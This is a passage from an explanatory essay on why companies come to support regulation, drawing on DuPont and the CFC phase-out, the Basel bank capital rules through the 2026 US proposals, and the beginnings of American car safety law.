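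The pressure soon eased. The Academy lowered its estimate to between 2% and 4%, and the Reagan administration had little interest in new restrictions. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes. Heckert, who later became chairman, explained that substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive".

### The ozone hole and the request of 1986

In 1985 British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. Earlier models had predicted a slow decline over decades, and scientists disagreed about whether CFCs or natural processes were causing the loss. Before they settled the question, environmental groups demanded immediate cuts, and EPA officials said that CFC production would have to fall by 85% to stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere.

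By June 1986, growing use of CFCs in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had made up for the loss of the American aerosol market. That month, two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, began to reassess the science. They found that continued growth in CFC use would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tested. Steed and the director of the Alliance also believed that strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted first. DuPont's senior managers agreed that the world should hold CFC production at its existing level.

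DuPont waited for the Alliance to change its position before announcing its own in September 1986. Its published statement supported an international agreement to limit CFC emissions and asked that any further American rules be consistent with that agreement. The company still saw no immediate danger at current emission levels. The statement did not mention the Antarctic hole, and it cited measurements that showed no persistent change in the world's total ozone over twenty years. DuPont's argument for limits was that scientists could not yet say how much growth in emissions would be safe.

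In the statement, DuPont also came close to describing the trap. It wrote that neither the market nor regulatory policy had given companies the incentives they needed to bring substitutes to market. With those incentives, it thought substitutes could be available in volume in about five years.

European producers suspected that DuPont had made a secret breakthrough. They reluctantly accepted a limit but wanted one that allowed some growth. The EPA and environmental groups took the five-year estimate as evidence that a complete phase-out was possible and pressed for one within ten years. DuPont preferred a transition of twenty to thirty years.

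The Montreal Protocol, adopted on 16 September 1987, required industrial countries to halve their production of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. This was considerably stricter than the freeze DuPont had proposed a year earlier, but less strict than what the company feared from Congress and the EPA. Maxwell and Briscoe write that DuPont's support also depended on assurances from American officials that the treaty would not give European producers an advantage. Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations.

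### The decision of March 1988

On 15 March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists brought together by NASA, published new measurements showing that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7–3%, and by up to 6% in winter. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. He and Steed advised the head of DuPont's Freon division that CFC production had to stop almost entirely if the stratosphere was to recover, and senior managers agreed in less than a week. On 24 March the company announced that it would phase out CFCs completely, with a target date of 2000.

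DuPont has always attributed this decision to science. One of its officials told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects "one time that week". McFarland (2007) testified in *Statement of Mack McFarland, Ph.D* that the company acted voluntarily and alone, more than two years before governments agreed to do the same. Haas (1992) gives a related explanation in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, arguing that a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials persuaded both DuPont and the American government, and that this changed the choices open to everyone else.

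Maxwell and Briscoe think DuPont acted out of both profit and fear. CFCs earned little, substitutes were expected to earn more, and DuPont was better placed than most of its rivals to develop them. It also preferred a moderate treaty to a strict American law. They say the important decision came in 1986 and the 1988 announcement only sped up a change already under way. A manager at ICI also saw nothing new in the announcement, since it had been clear for some time that CFCs would eventually disappear. Maxwell and Briscoe add that a DuPont vice-president urged his colleagues to act before another producer could announce a phase-out and take the credit.

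Falkner agrees that the science did not settle the matter, since the panel's findings were not conclusive and did not require any particular policy. He thinks DuPont could have kept defending the Montreal limits, as most companies that used CFCs did. He argues that it chose to get ahead of a trend it could no longer stop, hoping for more say in how the phase-out worked. He also notes that CFCs made up only 2% of DuPont's revenue in 1987, so it had much less to lose than a company that made only CFCs.

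The dates suggest that science was not the only reason DuPont changed its position. The Academy's prediction of 16% was surely credible research, yet DuPont responded with a lobbying campaign instead of honouring its pledge. The company was also still calling the evidence uncertain when it first asked for limits. But profit alone does not explain the timing any better. Without a ban, substitutes would have been just as hard to sell in 1980 as in 1986, yet DuPont opposed a ban in 1980. Maxwell and Briscoe also do not quote any internal document in which managers say they wanted a treaty in order to sell substitutes.

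DuPont's situation changed between 1980 and 1986 because the ozone hole revived the threat of a strict law at home. The anticipation view therefore best explains when DuPont asked for binding rules. The prospect of profitable substitutes helps explain why it then supported a complete phase-out when it could have kept defending a 50% cut. Science mattered to both decisions, partly because it made the threat of a law believable.

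The patents on the original CFCs must have expired decades before 1986, which contradicts the popular story that DuPont turned against the chemicals because its patents were about to expire. Researchers at General Motors had discovered Freon in the 1920s, and American patents then lasted seventeen years. By the 1970s other companies owned nearly half of American CFC production capacity. DuPont officials also told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents had not influenced the decision, though their denial alone would be weak evidence. This reasoning does not apply to patents on the substitutes, which could keep new competitors out of the market that the treaty created.

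The German producers fit the escape view somewhat better. In April 1989 Hoechst and Solvay, Germany's only CFC producers, promised to stop production by 1995. They asked their government to press for matching cuts across Europe, so that competitors would have to meet the same standard. Like Mattel with its toy tests, they committed themselves before asking for the rule. However, stopping cost Hoechst relatively little. CFCs provided only 0.5% of its sales, it was already moving out of cheap bulk chemicals, and environmental groups were campaigning against it.

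### Where the rule went further than DuPont wanted

In 1987 DuPont had wanted decades to make the change. The deadline for industrial countries turned out to be less than ten years away.

| Date | Decision | Limit on CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| September 1987 | Montreal Protocol | Half by the end of the 1990s |
| March 1988 | DuPont's announcement | None by 2000 |
| June 1990 | London revisions | None by 2000 |
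| February 1992 | President Bush's announcement | No American production after 1995 |
| November 1992 | Copenhagen revisions | Almost none from 1996 |

At the London meeting, DuPont doubted that CFCs could be phased out completely by 1997, as the European Community wanted. But in 1991, with its substitutes nearly ready, its executives encouraged the EPA to speed up the American timetable. The company planned to stop production in 1994, a year before it had to. American carmakers then complained that 140 million cars had air conditioners that needed CFCs, and the government asked DuPont to keep making them for another year.

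The timetable therefore no longer constrained DuPont much once it had something else to sell. Other decisions were less welcome, such as the tax Congress imposed on CFCs, which took away part of the windfall from limits on production. A limit makes a product scarce, so its price rises although it costs no more to make. If the price in the earlier example rose from 1.00 to 3.00 a kilogram, a producer that could sell only 50 kilograms would make a profit of more than 100 instead of 5, without having developed anything new.

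Congress also restricted many of the chemicals DuPont hoped to sell next. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) contain chlorine but do less damage to ozone than CFCs, and the Montreal Protocol did not control them at first. DuPont planned to meet as much as 40% of future demand for CFCs with HCFCs. It told Congress that even the possibility of regulation would discourage investment in substitutes. Congress nevertheless limited HCFCs in 1990 and provided for an eventual ban on HCFC-22, the most widely used of them. DuPont was defending its own plants, but its argument was also reasonable, since users with no alternative might have kept their CFCs for longer.

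Customers damaged DuPont's plans more than legislators did. Electronics companies used CFC-113 to clean circuit boards, and these sales were the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. The industry had insisted that it could not do without the chemical, and the American military required its suppliers to use it. But in 1988 the telephone company AT&T and a partner, Petroferm, announced that a cleaner made from natural ingredients would also work. Other companies switched to water-based cleaning or redesigned their processes so that the boards needed no cleaning. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992, while the chemical industry was still looking for a replacement.

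European makers of spray cans likewise chose hydrocarbons, which were cheaper, over the HCFCs that producers offered them. In Germany, Greenpeace worked with a nearly bankrupt refrigerator factory to develop a model cooled by hydrocarbons. By 1996 hydrocarbon models had 90% of the German household market. They made no headway in North America, mainly because of safety regulations there.

A firm that asks for a ban on its own product in order to sell the replacement is taking a risk, because the ban can't make customers buy the replacement.

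### What the producers kept

At London, developing countries pointed out that industrial countries consumed more than 80% of the world's CFCs, and asked for money and access to the technology for making substitutes. Industrial countries set up a fund and promised to make access easier, but they rejected compulsory licensing, which would have forced companies such as DuPont to let others use their processes. That refusal protected the part of the business DuPont cared about most. Small producers, especially in developing countries, could not compete in the new markets. The large companies also planned to specialise in different chemicals, which reduced competition between them.

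The producers also won time for HCFCs. The London agreement only urged countries to stop using them by 2040, or by 2020 if possible. When governments set a binding date at Copenhagen in 1992, American negotiators secured permission to use HCFCs in air conditioning for large buildings until 2030.

The treaty therefore gives some support to the advantage view, but DuPont's largest competitors, ICI and Atochem, had the same long-term interests and shared in the gains. If anyone lost out, it was the small firms and the customers who kept buying specialised chemicals at higher prices.

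It is uncertain whether DuPont made more money in the end. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that DuPont and other large producers benefited substantially. Falkner thinks there was never a solution in which everyone won, because the producers lost a profitable niche and had to invest heavily in substitutes. DuPont alone spent over $75 million on research in 1988 and 1989. Neither account includes figures for what DuPont later earned from the substitutes.

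Even so, the Montreal Protocol constrained DuPont. It made the company close a business it had defended for over a decade, and later revisions removed much of the HCFC market DuPont had expected in return.

### Has the ozone layer recovered?

A rule must also serve its stated purpose. Ozone-depleting chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen since about 2000, by roughly a third relative to the level before the hole appeared, according to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* from the WMO, the United Nations' weather agency. The 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if countries keep their current policies. Recovery is slow because CFCs remain in the atmosphere for a long time.

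The size of the hole in a single year is a poor guide to this trend. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992, and at its worst its ozone deficit was over 25% below the 1990–2010 average (WMO (2026)). The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years, with an average area of 9.6 million square miles. NOAA (2026), the American agency that monitors the atmosphere, attributes its size to an unusually strong ring of cold winds around the Antarctic. A NASA scientist estimated that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been as common as in 2000. This estimate is more informative than the ranking because it separates the effect of the chemicals from that of the weather.

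It is harder to say how much DuPont contributed to the ozone layer's recovery. The EPA was pressing for deep cuts before the company changed its position, so the United States might well have acted without DuPont's support. But DuPont's 1988 announcement broke up the industry's opposition to a complete phase-out and showed other governments that the largest producer thought one was feasible. It probably brought the end of CFCs forward by some years.

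### The replacements become the problem

Many users eventually replaced CFCs and HCFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and do not damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Scientists and carmakers already had doubts about HFCs in the early 1990s, when DuPont was investing in HFC-134a for refrigerators and car air conditioners.

DuPont later supported limits on HFCs too, and again it had a replacement. In February 2006 it announced that it had found alternatives to HFC-134a with only about 3% of its warming effect. The European Union had already decided to phase HFC-134a out of new car models from 2011. In May 2007 McFarland suggested to Congress that the United States cap the HFCs with the strongest warming effect. He also asked for a faster end to HCFCs, especially in developing countries, where the treaty did not limit their use until 2015 and then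 allowed it to continue at the 2015 level until 2040. Gradual cuts before 2040 would have been better for the ozone layer, and would also have moved customers sooner from HCFCs to the products DuPont was selling.

In 2016 governments added the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol to reduce HFCs in stages. The 2022 assessment estimated that the amendment would avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100 (International Ozone Commission, *World Ozone Day 2026*, 2026). By November 2026, 176 of the protocol's 198 parties had ratified it (allAfrica, *Rwanda*, 2026). Almost all parties have met their first targets, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), and world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. One year of decline does not establish a trend, and demand for air conditioning is growing quickly.

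In 2020 the United States passed its own law to phase down HFCs, the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act, which chemical producers supported. The law has so far survived in court. In 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to the EPA's powers under it (Kurt 2026, *SCOTUS Declines to Hear Refrigerant Case Seeking to Curb EPA Power*).

The Trump administration has weakened the rules that carry it out. In May 2026 the EPA relaxed its deadlines for changing to new refrigerants, giving some industries five more years. It presented this as relief for businesses, but many of them did not want it. American manufacturers objected to the delay for grocery refrigerators (Chemnick, 2026, *EPA's HFC delay tests Trump's made in America agenda*). In June three trade associations of distributors and contractors sued the agency over parts of the new rule. One of them, HARDI, called the departure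 from the original deadlines "legally flawed, economically reckless" (quoted in Slone, 2026, *HVACR Trade Groups Challenge EPA Refrigerant Rule in Federal Court*). California, other states and an environmental group have also sued. But Alta Refrigeration, a manufacturer in Georgia, is suing because it thinks the EPA did not relax the rules enough (McKenna, 2026, *The Trump Administration Praised a Georgia Manufacturer*).

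These lawsuits are weak evidence about why producers supported the law in 2020, because distributors and contractors do not make the chemicals. Many of their members had presumably also prepared for the original deadlines, and a delay helps competitors who had not. Still, the government now faces opposition from part of the industry when it loosens the rule, as it did earlier when it tried to impose one.

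## Bank capital: whether the rule bound the banks, and for how long

DuPont preferred an international limit on CFCs to an American one that would have left European producers free to continue. Large American banks had a similar worry in the 1980s. They had fought tighter capital requirements at home and lost, and then wanted foreign competitors, above all Japanese banks, to meet similar ones. The result was the Basel Accord of 1988, which set a common minimum capital requirement for international banks in the main industrial countries.

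### Why thin capital lets a bank charge less

A bank's capital is mainly the money that shareholders paid for their shares, plus the profits the bank has kept. The bank lends this money along with its deposits but doesn't have to repay shareholders, so losses reduce capital before they reach depositors. A bank that has lent 100 million, using 8 million of capital and 92 million of deposits, can lose 5 million and still repay every depositor. With 3 million of capital and 97 million of deposits, the same loss would leave it 2 million short.

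Capital costs more than deposits because shareholders take the first losses and expect a higher return. Suppose depositors accept 5% and shareholders want 15%. Ignoring taxes and running costs, a bank with 8% capital must charge borrowers 5.8%, while a bank with 3% capital can charge 5.3%. On a loan of 100 million, borrowing from the second bank saves the customer 500,000 a year.

This advantage persists partly because governments insure deposits and often rescue failing banks. Otherwise, much of it should disappear, because depositors would demand more interest from a riskier bank and shareholders would accept lower returns from a safer one. Oatley, in *The Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation*, explains that this safety net encourages banks to make risky loans, since they earn high interest if the borrowers repay and the public bears the loss if they don't. It also gives depositors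 little reason to avoid a thinly capitalised bank, so taxpayers in effect pay for part of its low prices.

Banks could be in a collective-action trap over capital, because they lend to each other and one bank's failure can bring down others. But the more reliably a government rescues failing banks, the less banks lose from each other's carelessness. They are then like the two firms that polluted a river at other people's expense and had no joint reason to ask for a rule.

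### A requirement the banks did not want

In 1982 Mexico and other Latin American countries could no longer service their debts. According to Oatley, the nine largest American commercial banks had made loans equivalent to 140% of their capital to Mexico, Argentina and Brazil alone, so a complete default would have made them insolvent as a group. The American government wanted the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to lend the debtors money so they could keep paying the banks. To do this, the IMF needed to increase its resources by 47%, including $8.4 billion from the United States.

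Congress had to approve the American share. The chairman of the House Banking Committee doubted that voters would welcome an "international bailout for adventurous U.S. bankers" when millions were out of work. Under the bargain that followed, Congress would provide the money, but American banks would face stricter regulation (Blom 2011, *Banking on the public*).

The banks resisted higher capital requirements, and the Federal Reserve, which is the American central bank and one of the country's bank regulators, partly sided with them. Its chairman, Paul Volcker, warned that the requirements would weaken American banks against foreign competitors. The regulators tried to prevent a law by proposing a mild five-point plan with no formal capital standard, but the banks rejected even that. The banks also successfully challenged the regulators' legal authority to set capital levels, which persuaded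 Congress to settle the matter itself. The International Lending Supervision Act of 1983 led to a capital standard for all American banks. It also gave the Federal Reserve a mandate to seek an international agreement, in response to the complaint about foreign competition.

In Oatley's account, by contrast, Congress made higher American requirements depend on an international agreement, which would have given the banks a reason to hope the talks failed. Blom's account is more detailed and puts the domestic standard first. Tamura (2005), in *Preference Formation, Negotiations and Implementation*, also writes that American bankers turned to politicians in the mid-1980s to undo a unilateral effort to raise their capital, which they could hardly have done unless such an effort was already under way.

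### Asking for a rule and asking to extend one

A firm's request for a new rule reveals more about its situation than a request for the government to extend an existing rule to its rivals. The example of two firms and a safeguard shows why. The table gives firm A's earnings in two versions of the example, one where careless firms damage each other's trade and one where only outsiders suffer.

| | No rule | Rule for A only | Rule for both firms |
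|---|---|---|---|
| Careless firms hurt each other | 6 | 3 | 8 |
| Only outsiders suffer | 10 | 5 | 8 |

Once the rule binds firm A, A gains if it is extended to a competitor, B, whether or not the firms were ever trapped in a race to the bottom. But A would have asked for a rule in the first place only if careless firms hurt each other. If only outsiders suffer, A would prefer no rule and asks for the extension as its second choice.

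The American banks' opposition to the 1983 Act does not settle which row describes them, since a trapped firm would also oppose a rule that bound it alone. Their rejection of a plan with no capital standard is more telling, as is the fact that, in Blom's account, they began to support international standards only when stricter regulation at home was coming. Bankers did tell interviewers that they cared about the soundness of the foreign banks they dealt with, but nothing in this history suggests that they would have asked for a capital rule if Congress had left them alone.

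### From a yawn to an agreement

In March 1984 Volcker presented his plans to the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of bank regulators from the main industrial countries. An insider recalled that the other members greeted the plans "with a yawn". The members had discussed bank capital for years but held different views on whether formal international standards were necessary.

The Bank of England was more interested. London had more American banks than any other European financial centre, and Britain already required banks to hold more capital against riskier loans. Banks in both countries encouraged a deal. The two sides negotiated quietly during 1986 and reached an agreement in January 1987.

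The agreement put pressure on other countries, because the United States and Britain could close the world's two leading financial centres to banks that did not meet a similar standard. American regulators postponed licences for several Japanese banks that wanted to enter the market. Japan's Ministry of Finance did not think its banks needed more capital, but it joined the talks.

The hardest question was what to count as capital. Japanese banks owned large stakes in other companies, and the rising stock market had made these worth far more than the banks had paid. Japan let its banks count 70% of these unrealised gains as capital. American and British negotiators objected because their own banks could not do this. The three countries compromised on 45% in September 1987.

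The talks then moved to the full Basel Committee, where smaller countries complained that the large ones had already settled the outline. They could still bargain over definitions. France, for example, wanted to count as capital the reserves its banks had built up against bad Latin American loans. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten countries adopted the Accord in July 1988 and gave banks until 1992 to comply.

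### How the 8% rule worked

The Accord required a bank to hold capital of at least 8% of its risk-weighted assets. The bank calculated these by multiplying each loan by a percentage that depended on the type of borrower.

| Loan of 100 million to | Risk weight | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| A company | 100% | 8 million |
| Home buyers, as mortgages | 50% | 4 million |
| A bank in a rich country | 20% | 1.6 million |
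| The government of a rich country | 0% | None |

"Rich" here means belonging to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. Foreign-currency loans to governments outside it had a weight of 100%, which reflected the Latin American crisis. None of those governments took part in the negotiations.

At least half of the capital had to be tier 1, meaning shareholders' equity and disclosed reserves. The rest could be tier 2, a looser category that included some long-term debt and the Japanese banks' stock market gains.

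Banks soon found ways to take more risk without holding more capital. The rule required capital equal to 8 percent of a company loan, whether the borrower had an excellent credit rating or was a heavily indebted start-up. The start-up paid more interest, so the rule rewarded banks for lending to it. Banks could also sell their safest loans to investors as securities. If a bank with 50 million in safe company loans and 50 million in risky ones sold the safe loans, its capital requirement would fall from 8 million to 4 million, but it would keep nearly all the risk. Oatley cites a Federal Reserve estimate that securities used for this purpose were worth more than a quarter of the total assets of the ten largest American banks.

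### Who was supposed to gain?

Scholars disagree about why governments agreed to the Accord. Ethan Kapstein saw it as the solution to a shared problem. Banks had expanded abroad, so a failure in one country could spread to others, but a government that made its own banks safer put them at a competitive disadvantage. A common standard let all the governments act at the same time. This is close to the escape view, except that governments, rather than companies, were the ones who found it hard to act alone.

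In *Redistributive Cooperation*, Oatley and Nabors (1998) take the advantage view, with a government acting on its banks' behalf. They deny that there was a joint gain, and argue that American politicians proposed an international rule to solve a political problem at home and to shift income from Japanese to American banks. They say other countries agreed only because the United States used its financial power to make the existing arrangements impossible to keep.

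David Singer argues that the regulators' own position explains more. They have to keep banks stable without making them uncompetitive, and if they fail at either, legislators may take over their decisions. An international standard protected the regulators' autonomy by letting them demand more capital without giving their banks a reason to complain about foreign rivals.

Each explanation fits part of the story. Central bankers had been moving towards agreement that capital mattered since the late 1970s, before the debt crisis, as Kapstein's account would suggest. But they did not turn this agreement into a binding standard until the United States and Britain threatened to shut out foreign banks, which is what Oatley and Nabors emphasise. Much as Singer would expect, Volcker resisted new requirements while Congress was considering them, then promoted an international standard once he could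 no longer prevent a domestic one.

Tamura argues that Japan's Ministry of Finance used the Accord as outside pressure, to strengthen its position in domestic politics and justify policies it already wanted. He disputes the idea that the United States simply forced an unfavourable rule on Japan. If he is right, the ministry gained from the agreement, even if Japanese banks did not.

### What happened to the Japanese banks

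Wagster's event study, *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks* (1996), found that the Accord brought shareholders of Japanese banks a gain of 31.63%, while shareholders of other banks saw no significant effect. Japanese banks' share prices should have fallen if the Accord had reduced their income. Wagster concluded that the Accord had not removed their pricing advantage.

It is difficult to tell how much of the gain came from the agreement, because Japanese share prices tripled between January 1986 and December 1989. Part of the gain may also reflect relief among investors who had feared that Japanese banks would lose access to New York and London. They could have welcomed almost any deal, particularly one that counted 45% of unrealised gains as capital. But Wagster's result makes it hard to argue that investors expected American banks to profit at Japanese banks' expense.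 Oatley and Nabors could still be right about what American politicians wanted from the Accord, because it may have failed to achieve it.

*In Search of a Level Playing Field* (Scott and Iwahara, 1995) likewise found that the Accord had done little to equalise competition between American and Japanese banks. The two countries still differed in their accounting and tax rules, their approaches to regulation and their policies on rescuing banks. Two banks with 8% capital do not compete on equal terms if lenders believe that one government will always save its banks and the other might not.

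The rule did eventually constrain Japanese banks, through the clause they had fought for, which let them count 45% of the unrealized gains on their shares as capital. A bank with 90 million in tier 1 capital and a gain of 200 million on its shares could count 90 million of the gain. That gave it 180 million in capital, enough to support 2,250 million in company loans. If the gain shrank to 50 million, the bank could count only 22.5 million, and its capital would support about 1,400 million in loans. If it had already lent the full 2,250 million, it would have to raise new capital or cut its lending by more than a third.

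The Japanese stock market lost over half its value between late 1989 and early 1992. Peek and Rosengren's *Japanese Banking Problems* reports that many major Japanese banks temporarily fell below the 8% capital minimum, including seven of the ten largest banks in the world. The banks protected their customers at home and cut their lending abroad. Their share of American commercial and industrial lending fell from about 18% in late 1991 to under 14% in early 1998.

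American banks therefore got some of the relief from Japanese competition that they had wanted, but a stock market crash was a large part of the reason. Japanese banks were also suffering from bad property loans, and would probably have retreated somewhat even without the Accord. Peek and Rosengren think the capital rule mattered, because Japanese banks had faced no explicit capital ratios until the mid-1980s, and studies found little or no connection between their capital and lending before then.

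Even so, Japan did not enforce the rule strictly. A bank's reported capital falls only when it admits that a loan has gone bad, and Japanese banks were slow to do so. Some lent struggling customers the money to pay the interest on their existing loans. One estimate put bad loans at 7% of all Japanese bank loans in 1992, well above the official figure. At that rate, a bank with 100 million in loans and 8 million in reported capital would have 7 million in bad loans. If it recovered only half of that, it would lose 3.5 million, so its real capital would be 4.5 million. Tamura blames weak domestic institutions and regulators' unwillingness to act, and concludes that Japan fell short of the spirit of the Accord throughout the 1990s.

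The effect on banks elsewhere is less clear. For many countries a formal minimum was new, and 8% was often more than their banks had held before. But large American banks had already started to rebuild their capital after the debt crisis, so a rise in their ratios after 1988 would not prove that the Accord caused it. In *Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour*, Jackson, Furfine and colleagues (1999) reviewed the evidence for the Basel Committee, asking whether banks held more capital than they would have without the rule and how they met the requirement. Raghavan, in *BIS study confirms some perceptions of Basle accord*, reports their view that banks may have cut lending when raising new capital was too expensive. Cutting lending makes a bank safer, but it also makes it harder for the bank's customers to borrow.

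### Letting banks measure their own risk

By the late 1990s both banks and regulators wanted to replace the crude risk weights. Large banks had developed statistical models to estimate how much they could lose, and they argued that the models measured risk better than five or so fixed categories. The revised agreement of 2004, known as Basel II, let banks with approved models use their own estimates.

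Under the new approach, a bank estimated the probability that each borrower would default within a year, and a formula turned this into a capital requirement. Suppose a bank had lent a company 100 million, with two and a half years left on the loan, and would lose 45% of it in a default. The bank would need about 7.4 million in capital if it put the probability of default at 1%, and about 5.6 million if it put it at 0.5%. The 1988 rule required 8 million in either case. A bank could therefore reduce its requirement by lending to safer companies, or by being more optimistic about the companies it already lent to.

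The Institute of International Finance, which represents large international banks, lobbied for the use of models. Blom argues that it succeeded partly because the Basel Committee gave such banks good access, and partly because nearly everyone involved already favoured this kind of solution. Participants with doubts were reluctant to voice them. Daniel Tarullo, who later joined the Federal Reserve's board, thought the process resembled groupthink.

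A more charitable account is that regulators were learning from people who understood the subject better. The sociologist Sven Kette argued that modern banking had become too complex for regulators to set good rules without the banks' help. Regulators also overrode fierce industry opposition when Basel II required capital against operational risk, such as losses from fraud or computer failures.

The change favoured large banks. Building a model is a fixed cost, like the testing laboratories discussed earlier, so it pays only for a bank with many loans. Small and large banks therefore fought over the proposal. European governments also feared that American banks would benefit more, because fewer European banks used such models.

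In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2016), Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied how the models worked in practice, using data on individual loans in Germany, where banks adopted the new approach at different times. The banks' default estimates were systematically too low. Loans made under the new approach defaulted more often than loans under the old one, but required less capital. Large banks also expanded their lending at the expense of smaller banks that did not use models.

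The financial crisis could explain some of the errors, since hardly any model predicted how many borrowers would default. But the banks charged higher interest on the loans made under the new approach, which suggests they knew these loans were riskier than they had officially estimated. The Accord had begun with legislators who wanted banks to hold more capital, but its successor, sixteen years later, let the largest banks influence how much they had to hold.

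### Tighter after 2008, looser since 2025

After the 2008 financial crisis, governments agreed on stricter standards, called Basel III, which required more capital and more of it as shareholders' equity. They also added a leverage ratio, which compares capital with total assets and ignores risk weights. A bank with 8 million in capital and 200 million in mortgages, weighted at 50%, has a risk-weighted ratio of 8% but a leverage ratio of only 4%. The leverage ratio therefore makes it harder for banks to use low risk weights to hide how little capital they have.

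In 2013 the United States adopted the first part of Basel III, with requirements stricter than the international minimum. Critics had long warned that such requirements would hurt American banks abroad. Yet Money and Banking's *Basel Endgame* points out that large American banks have persistently earned higher returns on equity than large European ones. Those returns also reflect other factors, including a stronger American economy, but they suggest that a bank can compete well without keeping its capital low.

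Governments agreed on the final parts of Basel III in 2017 and 2019. In July 2023 American regulators proposed a package to implement them, known as the Basel endgame. It would have raised capital requirements for the largest banks by nearly 20%. The industry strongly opposed it, arguing that it would restrict lending and drive business to other countries or to firms outside banking regulation. Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, proposed a smaller increase of 9%, according to Banking Dive, but this failed too.

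By mid-2025 the Bank of England and the European Central Bank had delayed parts of their own implementation, citing American inaction. Foreign regulators now worried about laxer rules in the United States, much as American banks had complained in the 1980s about the rules their foreign competitors faced.

On 19 March 2026, American regulators published new proposals. Freshfields' *Basel III Endgame Take Two* gives the Federal Reserve staff's estimates for the largest banks, measured in common equity tier 1, the strictest category of capital.

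| Change | Effect on requirement |
|---|---|
| Final parts of Basel III | +1.4% |
| Smaller surcharge for the largest banks | −3.8% |
| Changes to stress tests | −2.4% |
| Total | −4.8% |

On their own, the Basel standards would have raised requirements slightly, but other changes more than offset the increase. Smaller banks would get a larger reduction, of 7.8%. A package designed to help large banks at the expense of small ones would presumably have given large banks the larger reduction, so the advantage view does not explain these proposals well.

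The regulators would also stop the largest banks from using their own models for credit risk, the main innovation of Basel II. The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) would keep models only for market risk, the danger that a bank's trading positions lose value. For market risk, the proposal is more lenient than the international agreement, which uses a standard formula to set a floor under the models' results. The American version would use the formula as a ceiling. If the formula required 100 million in capital, a bank whose model required 60 million would hold 60 million, and a bank whose model required 130 million would hold 100 million.

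Barr, by then an ordinary member of the board, cast the only vote against the package. In *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr* (2026), he counted more than 20 material departures from Basel III that weakened it, and feared that they could set off a "race to the bottom" among countries. He calculated that, together with an earlier change to the leverage rules, the proposals would reduce the largest banks' tier 1 requirements by 6%, or $60 billion. In *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026), the regulators had already described the reduction as modest and said that banks would still have substantially more capital than before the 2008 crisis. Both can be right, because requirements rose so much after 2008 that a cut of this size would reverse only part of the increase.

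In June, large banks pressed the Federal Reserve to further ease a proposal that already lowered their requirements (Reuters, *U.S. banks to make final push on capital rule changes*, 2026). A firm that valued a rule as protection from a race to the bottom would not do this. The changes to the stress tests became final on 30 September (Federal Reserve, 2026). On 1 December Michelle Bowman, Barr's successor as vice chair for supervision, told Congress that she expected a final vote on the Basel rules by the end of the month (Schroeder, *Bowman*, 2026). Regulators in London and Frankfurt will then have to decide whether to hold their own banks to the stricter international version.

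## Car safety: what happened when the industry offered to police itself

DuPont and the large American banks eventually asked for a binding rule, whatever their motives, but American carmakers asked to write voluntary standards together instead. They made that offer in 1966, when Congress was preparing a car safety law, and accepted federal standards only after it failed. Their history shows how a rule can constrain an industry that never sincerely asked for one, and why companies may later come to support it.

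### Did safety sell?

In the 1950s American carmakers generally blamed accidents on drivers and doubted that buyers would pay for safer cars. *An Analysis of Industry Responses to Federal Regulations in Safety Requirements* (Bunch and Kubacki, 1978) describes a feeling in the industry that companies could not recover the extra cost of safer designs. If that was right, a company that added padding and stronger door latches would earn less on each car than its rivals.

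Some doctors thought this called for a law, and they, rather than the companies, argued that no manufacturer could carry out a complete safety programme by itself. C. Hunter Sheldon made that argument in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1955 and proposed a national body to keep unsafe cars off the market. According to *Safety Sells*, Albaum's (2005) history of the airbag, the association's delegates then urged the president to seek legislation.

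Ford tried selling safety in 1956. Robert McNamara, one of its senior executives, believed the industry had a responsibility to deal with accidents and that the government might intervene if it didn't. Ford fitted safety door latches and a deep-dish steering wheel, whose hub sat further from the driver's chest. It offered seat belts and padded dashboards as options, and made safety the theme of its advertising. But Chevrolet, owned by General Motors (GM), sold far more cars early in the model year. Ford quietly changed its advertising, and many people in the industry concluded safety did not sell.

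Chevrolet's lead is weak evidence for that conclusion, because the two brands also differed in styling and power. Some Ford executives thought their sales would have been even lower without the campaign. In *Seat Belts*, a study for the federal road safety agency, Ronan (1979) argues that safety did sell. One in seven buyers of new Fords ordered belts, far more than the company had expected. But most buyers did without them, and those who ordered belts might have bought a Ford anyway, so the figure doesn't show that belts won Ford any customers.

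Even if safety did not sell, the carmakers were in a collective-action trap only if they all lost money because their cars were dangerous. Sales figures from 1966 suggest that they didn't. Time reported that they sold 846,710 cars in March, a record for any month, while Congress was holding hearings on road deaths. But sales of GM's Corvair, the subject of more than 100 lawsuits, were running 30–40% below the previous year's. Buyers who heard that one model was dangerous seem to have avoided it and bought another car, so the Corvair's reputation hurt GM but not its rivals.

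The Corvair case also suggests that buyers cared about safety when they knew about it. But they usually had no way to compare cars, and the Senate Commerce Committee wrote in 1966 that the individual buyer was "incapable of evaluating the comparative safety of competing model cars". A company that spent money on safety could therefore expect little reward, but the industry as a whole had no obvious reason to want a law.

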